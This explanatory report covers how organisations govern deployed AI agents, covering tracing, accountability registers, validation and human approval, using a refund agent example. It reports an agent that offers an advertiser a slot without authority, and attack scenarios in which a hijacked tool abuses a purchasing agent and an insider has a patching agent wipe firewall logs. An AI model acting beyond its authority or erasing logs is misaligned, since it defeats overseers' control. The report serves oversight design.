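# Controls for deployed AI agents: tracking executions, assigning accountability, validating performance and requiring human sign-off

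## What the four controls are and why agents need them

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, and the tools are other software, such as databases, payment systems and mailboxes. Organisations that let agents act in live systems rely on four controls. They record and monitor what the agent does, name the person accountable for each kind of decision, test the agent against a stated standard, and require a person's approval before it takes sensitive actions.

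People use the word "agent" loosely. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them partly by itself, using tools where its goal requires them. It reserves "agentic AI" for several agents that coordinate and divide up longer tasks. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates agents, in which the model directs its own steps and tool use, from workflows, in which programmers fix the path in code beforehand. Anthropic's distinction is more useful for setting up controls, because an engineer can read a workflow's path before release but can't do the same for an agent, whose path doesn't exist until the model picks it.

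### One refund, from request to email

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to handle 2,000 refund requests a day, 100 of them for more than 200 euros. The agent has three tools, which let it read orders, pay refunds and email customers.

A customer writes that the coffee machine she bought for 240 euros leaks. The retailer's software passes her message to the model, along with the refund policy and a description of each tool. To look up the order, the model writes a request naming the tool and the order number. Ordinary software runs the query, since the model can't access the order database directly, and adds the result to the text the model is working from. A tool call is any action that an agent requests from another system in this way, such as a database query, a payment or an email.

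The first tool call returns the order, which was delivered 34 days ago and cost 240 euros, paid by card. The policy allows 30 days for goods that customers have changed their minds about, and longer for faulty ones. The model treats the leak as a fault and chooses a full refund. It makes a second tool call to pay the refund and a third to email the customer that the money is on its way, and then it stops. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the request to the final action or stop.

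Anthropic describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop. Here, the model chooses what to do next after each result. It could have emailed the customer to ask for a photograph of the leak, looked up her earlier orders, or refused.

Two companies may be involved in that run. The provider supplies the model or the agent, and the deployer, here the retailer, uses it in its own work. The EU's AI Act defines both terms in law, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A retailer that builds an agent around a bought model and runs it under its own name can fit both definitions.

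### What sets an agent apart from a chatbot or a program

Given the same message, a chatbot would have explained the returns policy, and an employee would have decided whether to pay. Conventional refund software would have paid or refused according to a rule that a programmer had written. Nobody at the retailer had written a rule for a leak on day 34, so the model decided based on the policy and the customer's message.

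Agents can take different actions even when the prompts look identical, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Model behaviour is partly random, and the surrounding text and the state of other systems change between runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, running each task five times, and found only modest consistency even with the randomness setting at zero wherever the provider exposed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again.

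Even current agents often fail to repeat a success. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in a simulated organisation for a day and tested them on 100 everyday office tasks, three times per task. The best agent, running on the model Astra 6.2, had a pass rate of 68.2% on a single run. It solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once, but only 50.0% every time. The researchers picked tasks that at least one model had already failed, so these figures are not error rates for a refund desk. They do show that the retailer can learn little about the next run from one good demonstration.

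Agents also need controls because their actions can take effect before anyone reviews them. When a coding assistant proposes a change, a programmer usually reads it before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an unattended customer-service agent has no such check, because its output is the final action; an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. In the refund run, the money moves at the second tool call, before anyone at the retailer has read anything. Periods without review are also getting longer, at least in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found its coding agent working on its own for longer than before.

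In one CoworkerBench task, for example, the agent plays a television programming director on a day when a network broadcast displaces a local show. It updates the listings and tells the right departments. In two of three runs, it also emails an advertiser to offer a replacement slot before the sales manager has agreed to one. In one of those two runs, it tries to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser has already received the email.

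Rabanser and colleagues tested customer-service agents on simulated airline bookings, where they had to issue refunds and process cancellations. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke far fewer rules overall, and severe breaches were rare.

### Four questions about 240 euros

If somebody later disputes the coffee-machine refund, the finance department will want to know what happened, who is accountable for it, whether the agent was good enough to do this work, and whether anyone should have let the payment go ahead. The department needs a different control to answer each question, and most of the controls require work at more than one point in time.

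| Control | Question | Before release | During a run | After a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking executions | What happened? | Engineers choose which steps to record | Software stores each tool call and its result; a monitor can raise an alarm or stop the run | Staff reconstruct disputed refunds and look for patterns |
| Assigning accountability | Who answers for it? | Management names an owner for each class of decision | The owner can halt the agent | The owner explains errors and changes what caused them |
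| Validating performance | Is the agent good enough? | Testers compare results on sample requests with a threshold | | Testers check live results, since performance can change |
| Requiring human sign-off | May this action go ahead? | Designers choose which actions need approval | The run pauses until a person approves, edits or rejects the action | Managers check how well the reviewers decide |

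The accountable owner has to be a named person with the power to change or stop the decisions in question, not a department or someone who only receives complaints. The AI Act defines performance as a system's ability "to achieve its intended purpose" but doesn't say what level is good enough, so the retailer has to set a performance standard. This is a measurable requirement with a threshold and a stated consequence for missing it. For example, the agent must decide at least 98 of 100 sample requests as the policy requires or stay out of service.

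### Why none of them works alone

Human sign-off can stop a bad payment before the money leaves, but the retailer cannot have people read all 2,000 requests a day and still save much by using an agent. Suppose it requires approval only for refunds above 200 euros, which make up 1 in 20 requests, and the agent gets 1 request in 100 wrong regardless of the refund's size. Of the 20 wrong decisions a day, one would reach a reviewer. The other 19 would go through without review, and the retailer could find them only through testing and records.

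Approvals also need to be recorded. If a reviewer approves a 900-euro refund that turns out to be fraudulent, the retailer has to know who approved it and what that person saw on screen. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether the reviewer was careless or was misled by the agent's summary, and these problems need different fixes. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, therefore put approvals, overrides and corrections in the same execution record as the agent's own steps. In their example of a customer-service email agent, the log records the first draft, the pause for approval and the reviewer's instruction to change a date, after which the model rewrites the email. The example illustrates the design; they did not test it in a working business.

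An owner without records is in a worse position than the reviewer. The Australian guidance describes a wrong payment made by several agents that share the approval work, with one planning, one retrieving information and one executing. Each agent had access only to its own part, and the logs are fragmented. Nobody can establish which component or design choice caused the error, so nobody can fairly assign responsibility. If the retailer named its head of customer service as owner of all refunds below 200 euros, without records she could tell an auditor only that the agent had issued them.

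Testing is a weak control if a team chooses the passing score after seeing the results. If the agent scores 94% and the launch date is already fixed, the team will usually decide that 94% is acceptable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing begins. It also recommends repeated runs, because a single run can overstate the performance of an agent whose results vary. Rabanser and colleagues likewise suggest that an organisation require minimum scores on consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to live work. These minimums work only if somebody has the authority to hold back the release, so validation also depends on clear ownership.

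Leaving logs unread is certainly the easiest failure to fall into and may be the most common, though that is a guess. Agents produce long, repetitive records and can work faster than people can follow. Casual reading is not enough either. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and inherits the agent's wide access to contracts and payments. The audit log fills with legitimate-looking actions under a trusted identity. To spot the fraud, a reader must compare the entries with what somebody authorised the agent to do.

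The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites", and advise against relying on any single security mechanism. They base this advice on scenarios and long experience with other computer systems, and their guidance does not measure how much safer the combination makes an agent. The case for combining the controls rests on the gaps each one leaves, which can be identified without an experiment.

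### What better models and tighter permissions leave over

A better-behaved model would issue fewer bad refunds, but the retailer would still need to know how many remain under its own policy and who deals with them. Providers train models to follow instructions and avoid harmful actions, and the falling violation rates that Rabanser and colleagues report suggest that newer models do behave better. However, restraint seems to improve more slowly than competence. When Barres and colleagues gave models more reasoning effort, failures to do something required fell by 30%, while failures to refrain from something forbidden fell by only 10%. Agents passed 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was technical and 69.7% of those that depended on other people's roles and authority. Training aimed at restraint could still bring faster progress than added reasoning effort did, but the retailer will mostly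 have to use the model as its provider trained it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of the deployed agents surveyed run on off-the-shelf models steered by prompts alone.

Permissions are the other obvious remedy, and a sound one. The payment system can reject any refund that is larger than the original purchase or sent to a card other than the one used to pay, whatever the model requests. These limits prevent whole classes of error without anyone's judgement, so the retailer should set them first. But they cannot determine whether the coffee machine refund is right. A 240-euro refund on a 240-euro order is within every sensible limit, and the decision depends on whether the leak is real and what the policy says about day 34. Similarly, the television agent had every technical permission it needed to write to the advertiser, but it lacked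 the authority to make the offer, which an email system has no setting to control.

Permissions help most in protecting the controls. The Australian guidance describes an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies advise running agents where they cannot write to logs, and having the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

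## Naming who answers for each decision

Suppose the customer made up the leak in her coffee machine, and the retailer has lost 240 euros. Asking who was responsible could mean asking who caused the loss, who has to explain and correct it, or who pays for it.

The mistaken refund had several causes. The customer lied, the model accepted her claim, the manager who wrote the refund policy never specified what counts as proof of a fault, and the engineers let the agent pay without asking for a photograph. Working out how much each contributed could take weeks. Somebody has to step in sooner, because the agent may be paying similar claims in the meantime. The retailer bears the cost whatever investigators find, unless it can recover the money from the customer or the company that supplied the model.

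Organisations get into trouble when they treat who is accountable for an error, who caused it and who pays for it as one question. If the retailer waits to find the cause before it puts anyone in charge, nobody corrects the agent during the investigation. If it assumes that the person in charge caused the error, it will punish people for mistakes they couldn't have prevented. The accountable owner has to explain and correct the error whether or not she caused it, but she doesn't have to pay for it.

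### Drawing up the register

The retailer can start its list of decision types from the agent's three tools, since the agent can act only through them. Paying a refund and emailing a customer are obvious entries. Refusing a refund is easy to miss because no money moves, but it belongs on the list because a customer who is wrongly refused has more reason to complain than one who is overpaid. The list should also include decisions people make about the agent, such as replacing the model or rewriting its instructions, because one change can affect every later refund. Five or six types are probably enough for an agent this simple.

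Each type of decision then gets one owner. The same person can own several types, but two people shouldn't share one, since each may assume that the other is watching it. A good candidate is whoever would answer for the decision if an employee made it. That usually isn't one of the engineers who built the agent, since they don't usually decide things like how generous a refund policy should be.

The retailer should put the owner's powers in writing. At a minimum, she should be able to lower a limit, send a type of decision to staff or stop the agent without asking permission. Restarting the agent or raising a limit is less urgent and can require a second signature. She also needs a deputy with the same powers, because the agent will handle about 4,000 requests over a weekend when nobody can reach her. Every entry needs a review date, and the retailer should bring the review forward if the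 model, the tools or the owner's job changes.

Its register could take the following form, with people's names in place of the job titles.

| Decision type | Accountable owner | Deputy | What the owner can do alone | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay a refund of up to 200 euros | Head of customer service | Duty manager | Lower the limit, send cases to staff, stop the agent | Every three months |
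| Pay a refund above 200 euros | Head of customer service | Duty manager | Add a second approver, block these payments | Every three months |
| Refuse a refund | Head of complaints | Senior complaints adviser | Reopen cases, suspend automatic refusals | Every month for the first half-year |
| Email a customer | Head of customer communications | Duty manager | Restrict the agent to fixed texts, stop outgoing mail | Every three months |
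| Change the model, instructions or tools | Head of refund software | Lead engineer | Delay or reverse the change | Before each release |

The owner depends on other people, any of whom can contribute to a bad payment. The next table covers the four parties closest to the coffee-machine refund, assuming the retailer now requires approval above 200 euros.

| Party | How it could cause a wrong refund | What it must explain or correct | Does it pay? |
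| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business owner (head of customer service) | Leaves the policy vague about proof of a fault | The decision as a whole, to the customer, auditors and management; she changes the policy or the limit | The retailer normally bears the loss |
| Engineering team | Gives the agent an outdated policy, or lets payments bypass approval | The technical fault, to the owner; it repairs the software | The retailer normally bears the loss |
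| Approver | Approves a claim despite a warning on the screen | Why this payment looked acceptable, given what the screen displayed | The retailer normally bears the loss |
| Model provider | Replaces the model with one that reads the policy differently | Whatever the contract requires, such as notice of changes and known weaknesses | Only where the contract or the law makes it liable |

The retailer has the least control over the provider's row. It can order its own staff to explain themselves, but it can demand an explanation from the provider only if it negotiated that right before signing the contract.

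### Making authority traceable

A payment system accepts or rejects each request by checking a credential, a piece of data that identifies who is asking and what they may do. Giving an agent an employee's login is a mistake, although it is the easiest way to connect the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents often impersonate users this way and that outside services can't detect it. If the refund agent used the login of the head of customer service, her name would appear beside every refund, and nobody could tell which ones she had issued herself.

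The agent therefore needs its own identity and proof of who gave it authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked credentials, or tokens. An ordinary login token identifies the head of customer service. A second token identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations. The head of customer service then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two, specifies what the agent may do, and includes an expiry date or a way to cancel it. Before paying, the payment system can check that all three tokens are valid and belong together.

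The delegation token is only as good as the limits in it. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks ("handle claims about faulty goods") from limits on resources, such as which databases an agent can read. They recommend building on resource limits because ordinary software can enforce them even when an attacker has manipulated the model. Managers would rather write plain sentences, so the proposal uses a language model to translate these into formal rules for a person to approve. The researchers acknowledge that this person may miss a mistranslation, and they leave tests of the translation to future work. For the refund agent, it seems safer to have an engineer write the few rules by hand.

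Authority becomes harder to follow when one agent passes work to another. For example, the refund agent might decide on claims while a separate payment agent moves the money. The existing standard for such handovers is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. OAuth lets people give one online service access to their data on another, for example so that a calendar can read their flight bookings. The Token Exchange extension lets a program exchange the token it received for a new one to use with the next system. In delegation, the new token has a subject field for the person whose authority is being used and an actor field for the program using it. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the next system can't distinguish the program from the person.

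Actor fields can nest. The payment agent's token would list the head of customer service as the subject and the payment agent as the current actor, with the refund agent nested inside the actor field as the earlier actor. An auditor can trace the delegation chain from the payment back to the person if the retailer's logs preserve it.

Each agent should have fewer rights than the agent that hands it a task. The refund agent needs to read orders, make payments and send emails, but the payment agent only needs to make one payment, to one card, in the next minute. The token standard allows rights to be narrowed at each exchange but doesn't guarantee it, so the retailer has to configure the server that issues the tokens to narrow them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes some newer designs that use cryptography to stop anyone further down the chain from widening the permissions.

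Another limit of the standard is that systems may use only the subject and the current actor to decide on access; Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors as "informational only". If an attacker has taken over the refund agent, its name in the chain will help investigators afterwards but won't stop the payment.

The other concerns her power to stop the agent. Exchanging a token creates no lasting link between the old one and the new one, so cancelling the old one doesn't automatically cancel the new one. The standard's examples include one-minute and hour-long tokens. At a steady pace, the refund agent handles about 83 requests an hour. If the payment system doesn't check for cancellations, dozens of refunds could go through on an hour-long token after she has withdrawn the agent's authority, compared with one or two on a one-minute token.

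Engineers haven't yet agreed on how to verify a long delegation chain. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no widely deployed token format carries a chain that the recipient can check cryptographically. The draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and validating one. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), proposes a consistent way to represent agents that act for people in different companies. Verification is manageable inside the retailer's own company because the retailer runs the server that issues the tokens. When chains cross companies, the retailer should keep them short and record each handover itself.

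### Singapore's guidance

Singapore's government was early to publish guidance specifically for agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers upfront limits on risk, human accountability, technical controls, and users' responsibilities. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information launched it in January 2026 with a statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which stresses that humans are ultimately accountable. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. There is no penalty for ignoring it.

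IMDA maps the companies behind an agent: model developers, suppliers of platforms and tools, builders of the finished system, deployers and end users. The deployer stays accountable for what its agents do, no matter who built them, and should check that its contracts cover security, performance and data protection. If a supplier can't provide basics such as logs of tool calls or a separate identity for each agent, the deployer should choose another supplier or give the agent fewer tasks.

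Inside the deployer, the framework divides the work among four groups. Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent, and security teams set baseline protections and look for weaknesses by attacking it. Users follow the rules and report faults. This division is sensible, but it assigns work to groups and doesn't name a person who can be reached at any hour. One of the framework's case studies comes closer to naming an owner. At PwC Singapore, a "use case owner" is accountable for the responsible use and adequate human oversight of an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. A risk team advises, a development team maintains the software, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

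The framework's identity requirement is also a little loose. Every agent should have a unique identity that links it to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department", but only one of these is a person. If the retailer links its payment agent to the refund agent, the retailer should follow the links until it reaches a named person. The rules on authority are stricter. People shouldn't give an agent more rights than they hold themselves, and those rights should generally be narrow, temporary and non-transferable.

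Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, applies similar rules to its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Each run can therefore be traced to one director, who authorised it up to a known sum.

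IMDA advises deployers to set approval checkpoints before high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and to let users add their own. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. Taken literally, this advice would require a person to approve nearly everything the refund agent does. IMDA can't intend this, since it also accepts that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale.

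Its case study of Dayos, a software company, suggests a solution. Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it. An agent handles 60% of the tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and waits for an engineer to approve it. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate. The scheme also fits the retailer less well, because recovering a refund is harder than resetting a password, so the retailer would be relying on each unreviewed loss being small.

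IMDA also advises keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the deployer can require the approver to write a justification. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action, so a missing deputy at the retailer would delay refunds rather than let them through unchecked.

Deployers should then track how often reviewers reject or change an action, since a low rate may mean that they approve everything. A day without rejections can also happen by chance. If 1 in 100 of the retailer's proposed refunds is wrong and a flawless reviewer sees 100 a day, the chance of a day with nothing to reject is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. The chance of five such days in a row is below 1%. A manager would therefore probably be wrong to confront a reviewer after one day without rejections, but a month without any is a good reason to talk to the reviewer.

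### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act makes parts of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. These are mainly systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I. An agent that shortlists job applicants would normally count as high-risk. One that handles refunds for coffee machines almost certainly would not, so the retailer can treat the requirements as a voluntary model.

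Articles 12 and 14 deal with how providers design a system. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (European Commission). Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system (activemind.legal). The provider can build in the oversight measures or identify measures for the deployer to put in place (Mishcon de Reya).

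Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, according to activemind.legal's *Article 19* page. Deployers have the same duty for the logs they control, which the European Commission's *Article 26* text lists with their other obligations. They must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system at the workplace, and deployers must tell people affected by an Annex III system's decisions that it is in use.

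Article 26 comes closest to requiring an accountable owner. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". But the duty falls on the deployer, and the article doesn't make the overseer personally liable. An overseer also isn't quite an accountable owner, because someone who watches the system and can stop it meets much of the description without having any say over the policy the system follows.

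None of the four articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. A system already in use by then falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Companies often replace the models behind their agents, so it is risky to assume an old agent will stay exempt.

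The same regulation adds fines for breaching parts of Article 25. That article requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. For high-risk systems, the law therefore helps fill in the weakest row of the retailer's second table.

### Who pays

Courts and legislators have mostly refused to let companies shift blame onto their software. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy ruled out claims after travel.

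Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told the customer, Moffatt. The tribunal took the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that claim. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

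This was a small claim about wrong information, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot had no tools and made no payments, but the reasoning seems to apply to agents that do. If the refund agent emails a customer that 240 euros is on its way, the retailer will struggle to argue that the agent alone is responsible for the promise. South and colleagues connect the case with an older doctrine, apparent authority, under which a company can be bound by what its representative appears to have permission to do, though they caution that courts haven't settled how the doctrine applies to AI. The television agent from CoworkerBench, which offered an advertiser a slot before the sales manager had agreed, might well have committed its employer to the offer.

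California has a similar principle in law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault, and the plaintiff still has to prove the case.

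The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm caused by defects, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also become liable as a manufacturer. National laws must apply these rules to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

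The directive won't help much with refunds, because it compensates individuals for death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data files, not for a missing 240 euros. It would apply much more clearly if an agent running a heating system flooded a house. In the refund case, who pays depends mostly on consumer law and the retailer's contract with the provider.

All these rules settle what a company owes to outsiders. Air Canada had to pay, but the ruling didn't identify who at the airline should have kept the chatbot consistent with company policy.

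### The moral crumple zone

Naming the person who answers for a decision can also do harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame an accident on the human nearest to an automated system, even if that human had little control over the system. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the passengers. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

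One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only the command sent to the valve. The operators acted on what they could see, and much of the blame fell on them.

The refund desk could easily reproduce this. Suppose one approver handles all 100 refunds above 200 euros. A seven-hour shift with no other work allows about four minutes for each. If the retailer treats approval as an extra task and allows an hour a day, the approver gets 36 seconds, which is hardly enough to open the order. When a fraudulent refund gets through, the records will contain the approver's name and a click on "approve". Article 14 of the AI Act wants overseers to remain aware that they may rely too heavily on a system's output. Awareness won't give this approver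 any more time. (The evidence on how reviewers perform under such conditions comes later.)

The head of customer service faces a different risk because she answers for up to 1,900 smaller requests a day and reads almost none of them. She also can't find out for certain why the model treated one customer's account as credible and another's as doubtful.

The usual reply, and a good one, is that ownership must come with power, time and information. Article 26 already requires authority and support, though it doesn't mention time. By this standard, it makes little sense for the retailer to hold its head of customer service to account for a single wrong refund, because she can't prevent every one. She can answer for the limit she set, how quickly she noticed a pattern, and what she did next. The approver can answer for a decision only if the screen showed the relevant facts and there was time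 to read them.

But the reply describes how a company ought to behave, and Elish's point is that companies have reasons not to. Adding a name to a register costs less than hiring a second approver, and the managers who withheld the staff may also run the inquiry afterwards. Traceable credentials don't solve this and may make it worse, since a signed token precisely identifies the person who signed it.

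The retailer can reduce the danger by letting people refuse to be named as owners. Before the head of customer service accepts an entry in the register, she should be able to list what she needs to do the job, and the retailer should keep that list with the entry. If she asks for a second approver and the finance director says no, the finance director should replace her in the register as the owner of refunds above 200 euros.

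## Recording what an agent does

The head of customer service can explain a refund only if the retailer has recorded how the agent decided to issue it. Most software keeps logs, which are timestamped messages that engineers read when something breaks. An ordinary log might show that the payment system sent 240 euros at 14:09, but probably not which customer's message led to the payment or who approved it.

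A trace is a record of all the steps in a run, in order, with each step linked to its parent. An audit record is a trace that the retailer keeps as evidence, complete enough to check compliance and protected against alteration. Engineers can often use an incomplete trace to fix a slow agent, but settling a dispute requires an audit record.

### Building a trace

When the customer's message arrives, the retailer's software gives the run a random identifier. Each step gets its own identifier and also stores the identifiers of the run and of its parent, the step it belongs under. If the agent calls another system, the retailer's software sends the run and step identifiers with the request, so that the other system's entries join the same trace.

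The coffee-machine refund, now that payments above 200 euros need approval, could produce the following trace. Short numbers replace the random identifiers.

| Step | Parent | Type | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | Run | The customer's message arrives |
| 2 | 1 | Model call | The model asks for the order |
| 3 | 1 | Tool call | The agent's software requests the order |
| 4 | 3 | Attempt | The order database doesn't answer in time |
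| 5 | 3 | Retry | The database returns the order |
| 6 | 1 | Model call | The model asks to refund 240 euros |
| 7 | 1 | Tool call | The agent's software requests the payment |
| 8 | 7 | Refusal | The payment system holds the request because nobody has approved it |
| 9 | 7 | Approval | A reviewer approves the refund |
| 10 | 7 | Payment | The payment system sends 240 euros |
| 11 | 1 | Model call | The model writes the email |
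| 12 | 1 | Tool call | The mail system sends it |

Steps 8, 9 and 10 share a parent, so an auditor can see that the payment system refused a request, a person approved it, and the same request then went through. If the trace left out the refusal and the approval, it would look the same as one in which the agent had bypassed the rule.

*Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) recommends that the log entry for a model call cover the whole operation, including automatic retries, because otherwise a failure followed by a success looks like one fast call. For payments, the retailer should also record every attempt separately. A payment system can send the money and then fail to confirm it, so that a retry pays the customer twice. If the log kept only the final success, it would show a payment of 240 euros when 480 had left the account.

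If the retailer used a separate payment agent, step 7 would be a handover, and that agent's own model calls and tool calls would be recorded under it. A handover entry should name both agents and the authority passed from one to the other.

Parent links show where a step belongs in the run, but not what information it relied on. The email in step 12 promises 240 euros because of the result of step 10, but its parent is the run, not step 10. To reconstruct why the model wrote what it did, an investigator also needs the text that went into each model call.

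### OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions

The retailer can log all this with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides common formats and tools for recording what software does. Its conventions for AI give the fields standard names, so one viewer can display traces from different products. The example trace in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* has the same structure as the refund trace, with the agent's run at the top and an entry for each model call and tool call beneath it. OpenTelemetry calls each entry a "span".

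OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The old address now holds only a notice of the move (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). On 4 December, Holloran found everything in the new repository still marked "Development", meaning field names can change. A team that adopts the conventions should pin the version it uses and test its reports before upgrading.

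The conventions' omissions are a larger problem for an auditor. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* listed eight operations, including running an agent and executing a tool, but none for an approval, a refusal or a handover. Wang's August overview adds planning and workflows but also mentions no operation for approvals. The retailer will probably have to define entries for these events itself.

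The company also has to turn on the recording of each tool call's arguments and results. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the entry for a tool call should include the tool's name, but arguments and results are left out by default. The trace would then show that the agent called the refund tool, but not whether it asked for 24 euros or 2,400. There are good reasons for this default. Holloran notes that prompts contain customers' personal data, can exceed the size limits of monitoring systems, and often end up with a vendor whose access controls are looser than those on the company's own database.

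Sampling is another ordinary monitoring practice that doesn't suit an audit record. Engineers often keep only a fraction of traces to save money, and that fraction is enough to spot a slow database. If the retailer kept one in ten, it would discard 1,800 of each day's 2,000 runs, probably including the one that a customer later disputes. Under OpenTelemetry's text, software that copies prompts and outputs to separate storage should do so even when sampling discards the trace.

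Then somebody has to write the code that produces the entries. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this takes substantial engineering time for each new framework, and describes a test in which AI agents do much of the work and engineers review it. Providers have started to help. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October that exports OpenTelemetry traces from its platform. But a provider can record only what happens on its own systems. The retailer's payment software runs elsewhere, so the retailer's engineers must add the entries for it.

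Providers can use the same field name for different measurements. Holloran points out that OpenAI's input count includes text the provider has cached from earlier calls, while Anthropic's excludes it. If engineers copy both figures into the same field, a heavily cached Anthropic call appears to cost almost nothing.

Despite these gaps, using OpenTelemetry is better than designing a private format because it already covers the run, the model calls and the tool calls. The retailer can add its own fields for the rest.

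### One payment, field by field

The next table contains a full entry for step 10, the payment itself. The values are invented.

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run, step, parent | R-7f3a, 10, 7 | Which request led to this payment? |
| Sent, confirmed | 4 December 2026, 14:09:52 and 14:09:53 | When did the money move? |
| Agent and version | refund-agent 4.2 | Which software acted? |
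| Model requested, model that answered | Both the November release | Did the provider switch models? |
| Instructions, refund policy | Version 31, version 12 | Which rules did the agent have? |
| Authority | Delegation 8841, from the head of customer service | Who allowed the agent to pay refunds? |
| Tool | pay_refund | What kind of action was it? |
| Arguments | Order 58213, 240.00 euros, original card | How much did the customer get, and for what? |
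| Evidence | Links to steps 1 and 5 | What information did the model have? |
| Stated reason | Faulty goods, machine leaks | How did the model justify the refund? |
| Rule and result | Above 200 euros needs prior approval: passed | Did the payment comply? |
| Approval | Step 9, reviewer 0417, 240.00 euros, 14:09:40 | Who approved it, for what amount, and when? |
| Reviewer's screen | Stored copy 9-A | What did the reviewer see? |
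| Attempt | 1 of 1 | Could the customer have received the money twice? |
| Result | Paid, reference P-66102 | Does the payment provider's statement agree? |
| Previous fingerprint, own fingerprint, signature | Three strings of characters | Has anyone altered the record? |

Most of these fields come from ordinary software and are as reliable as that software. The stated reason is weaker evidence because it comes from the model, whose account of its own reasoning can be wrong. The reviewer appears as a number, and the retailer keeps the list matching numbers to names separately.

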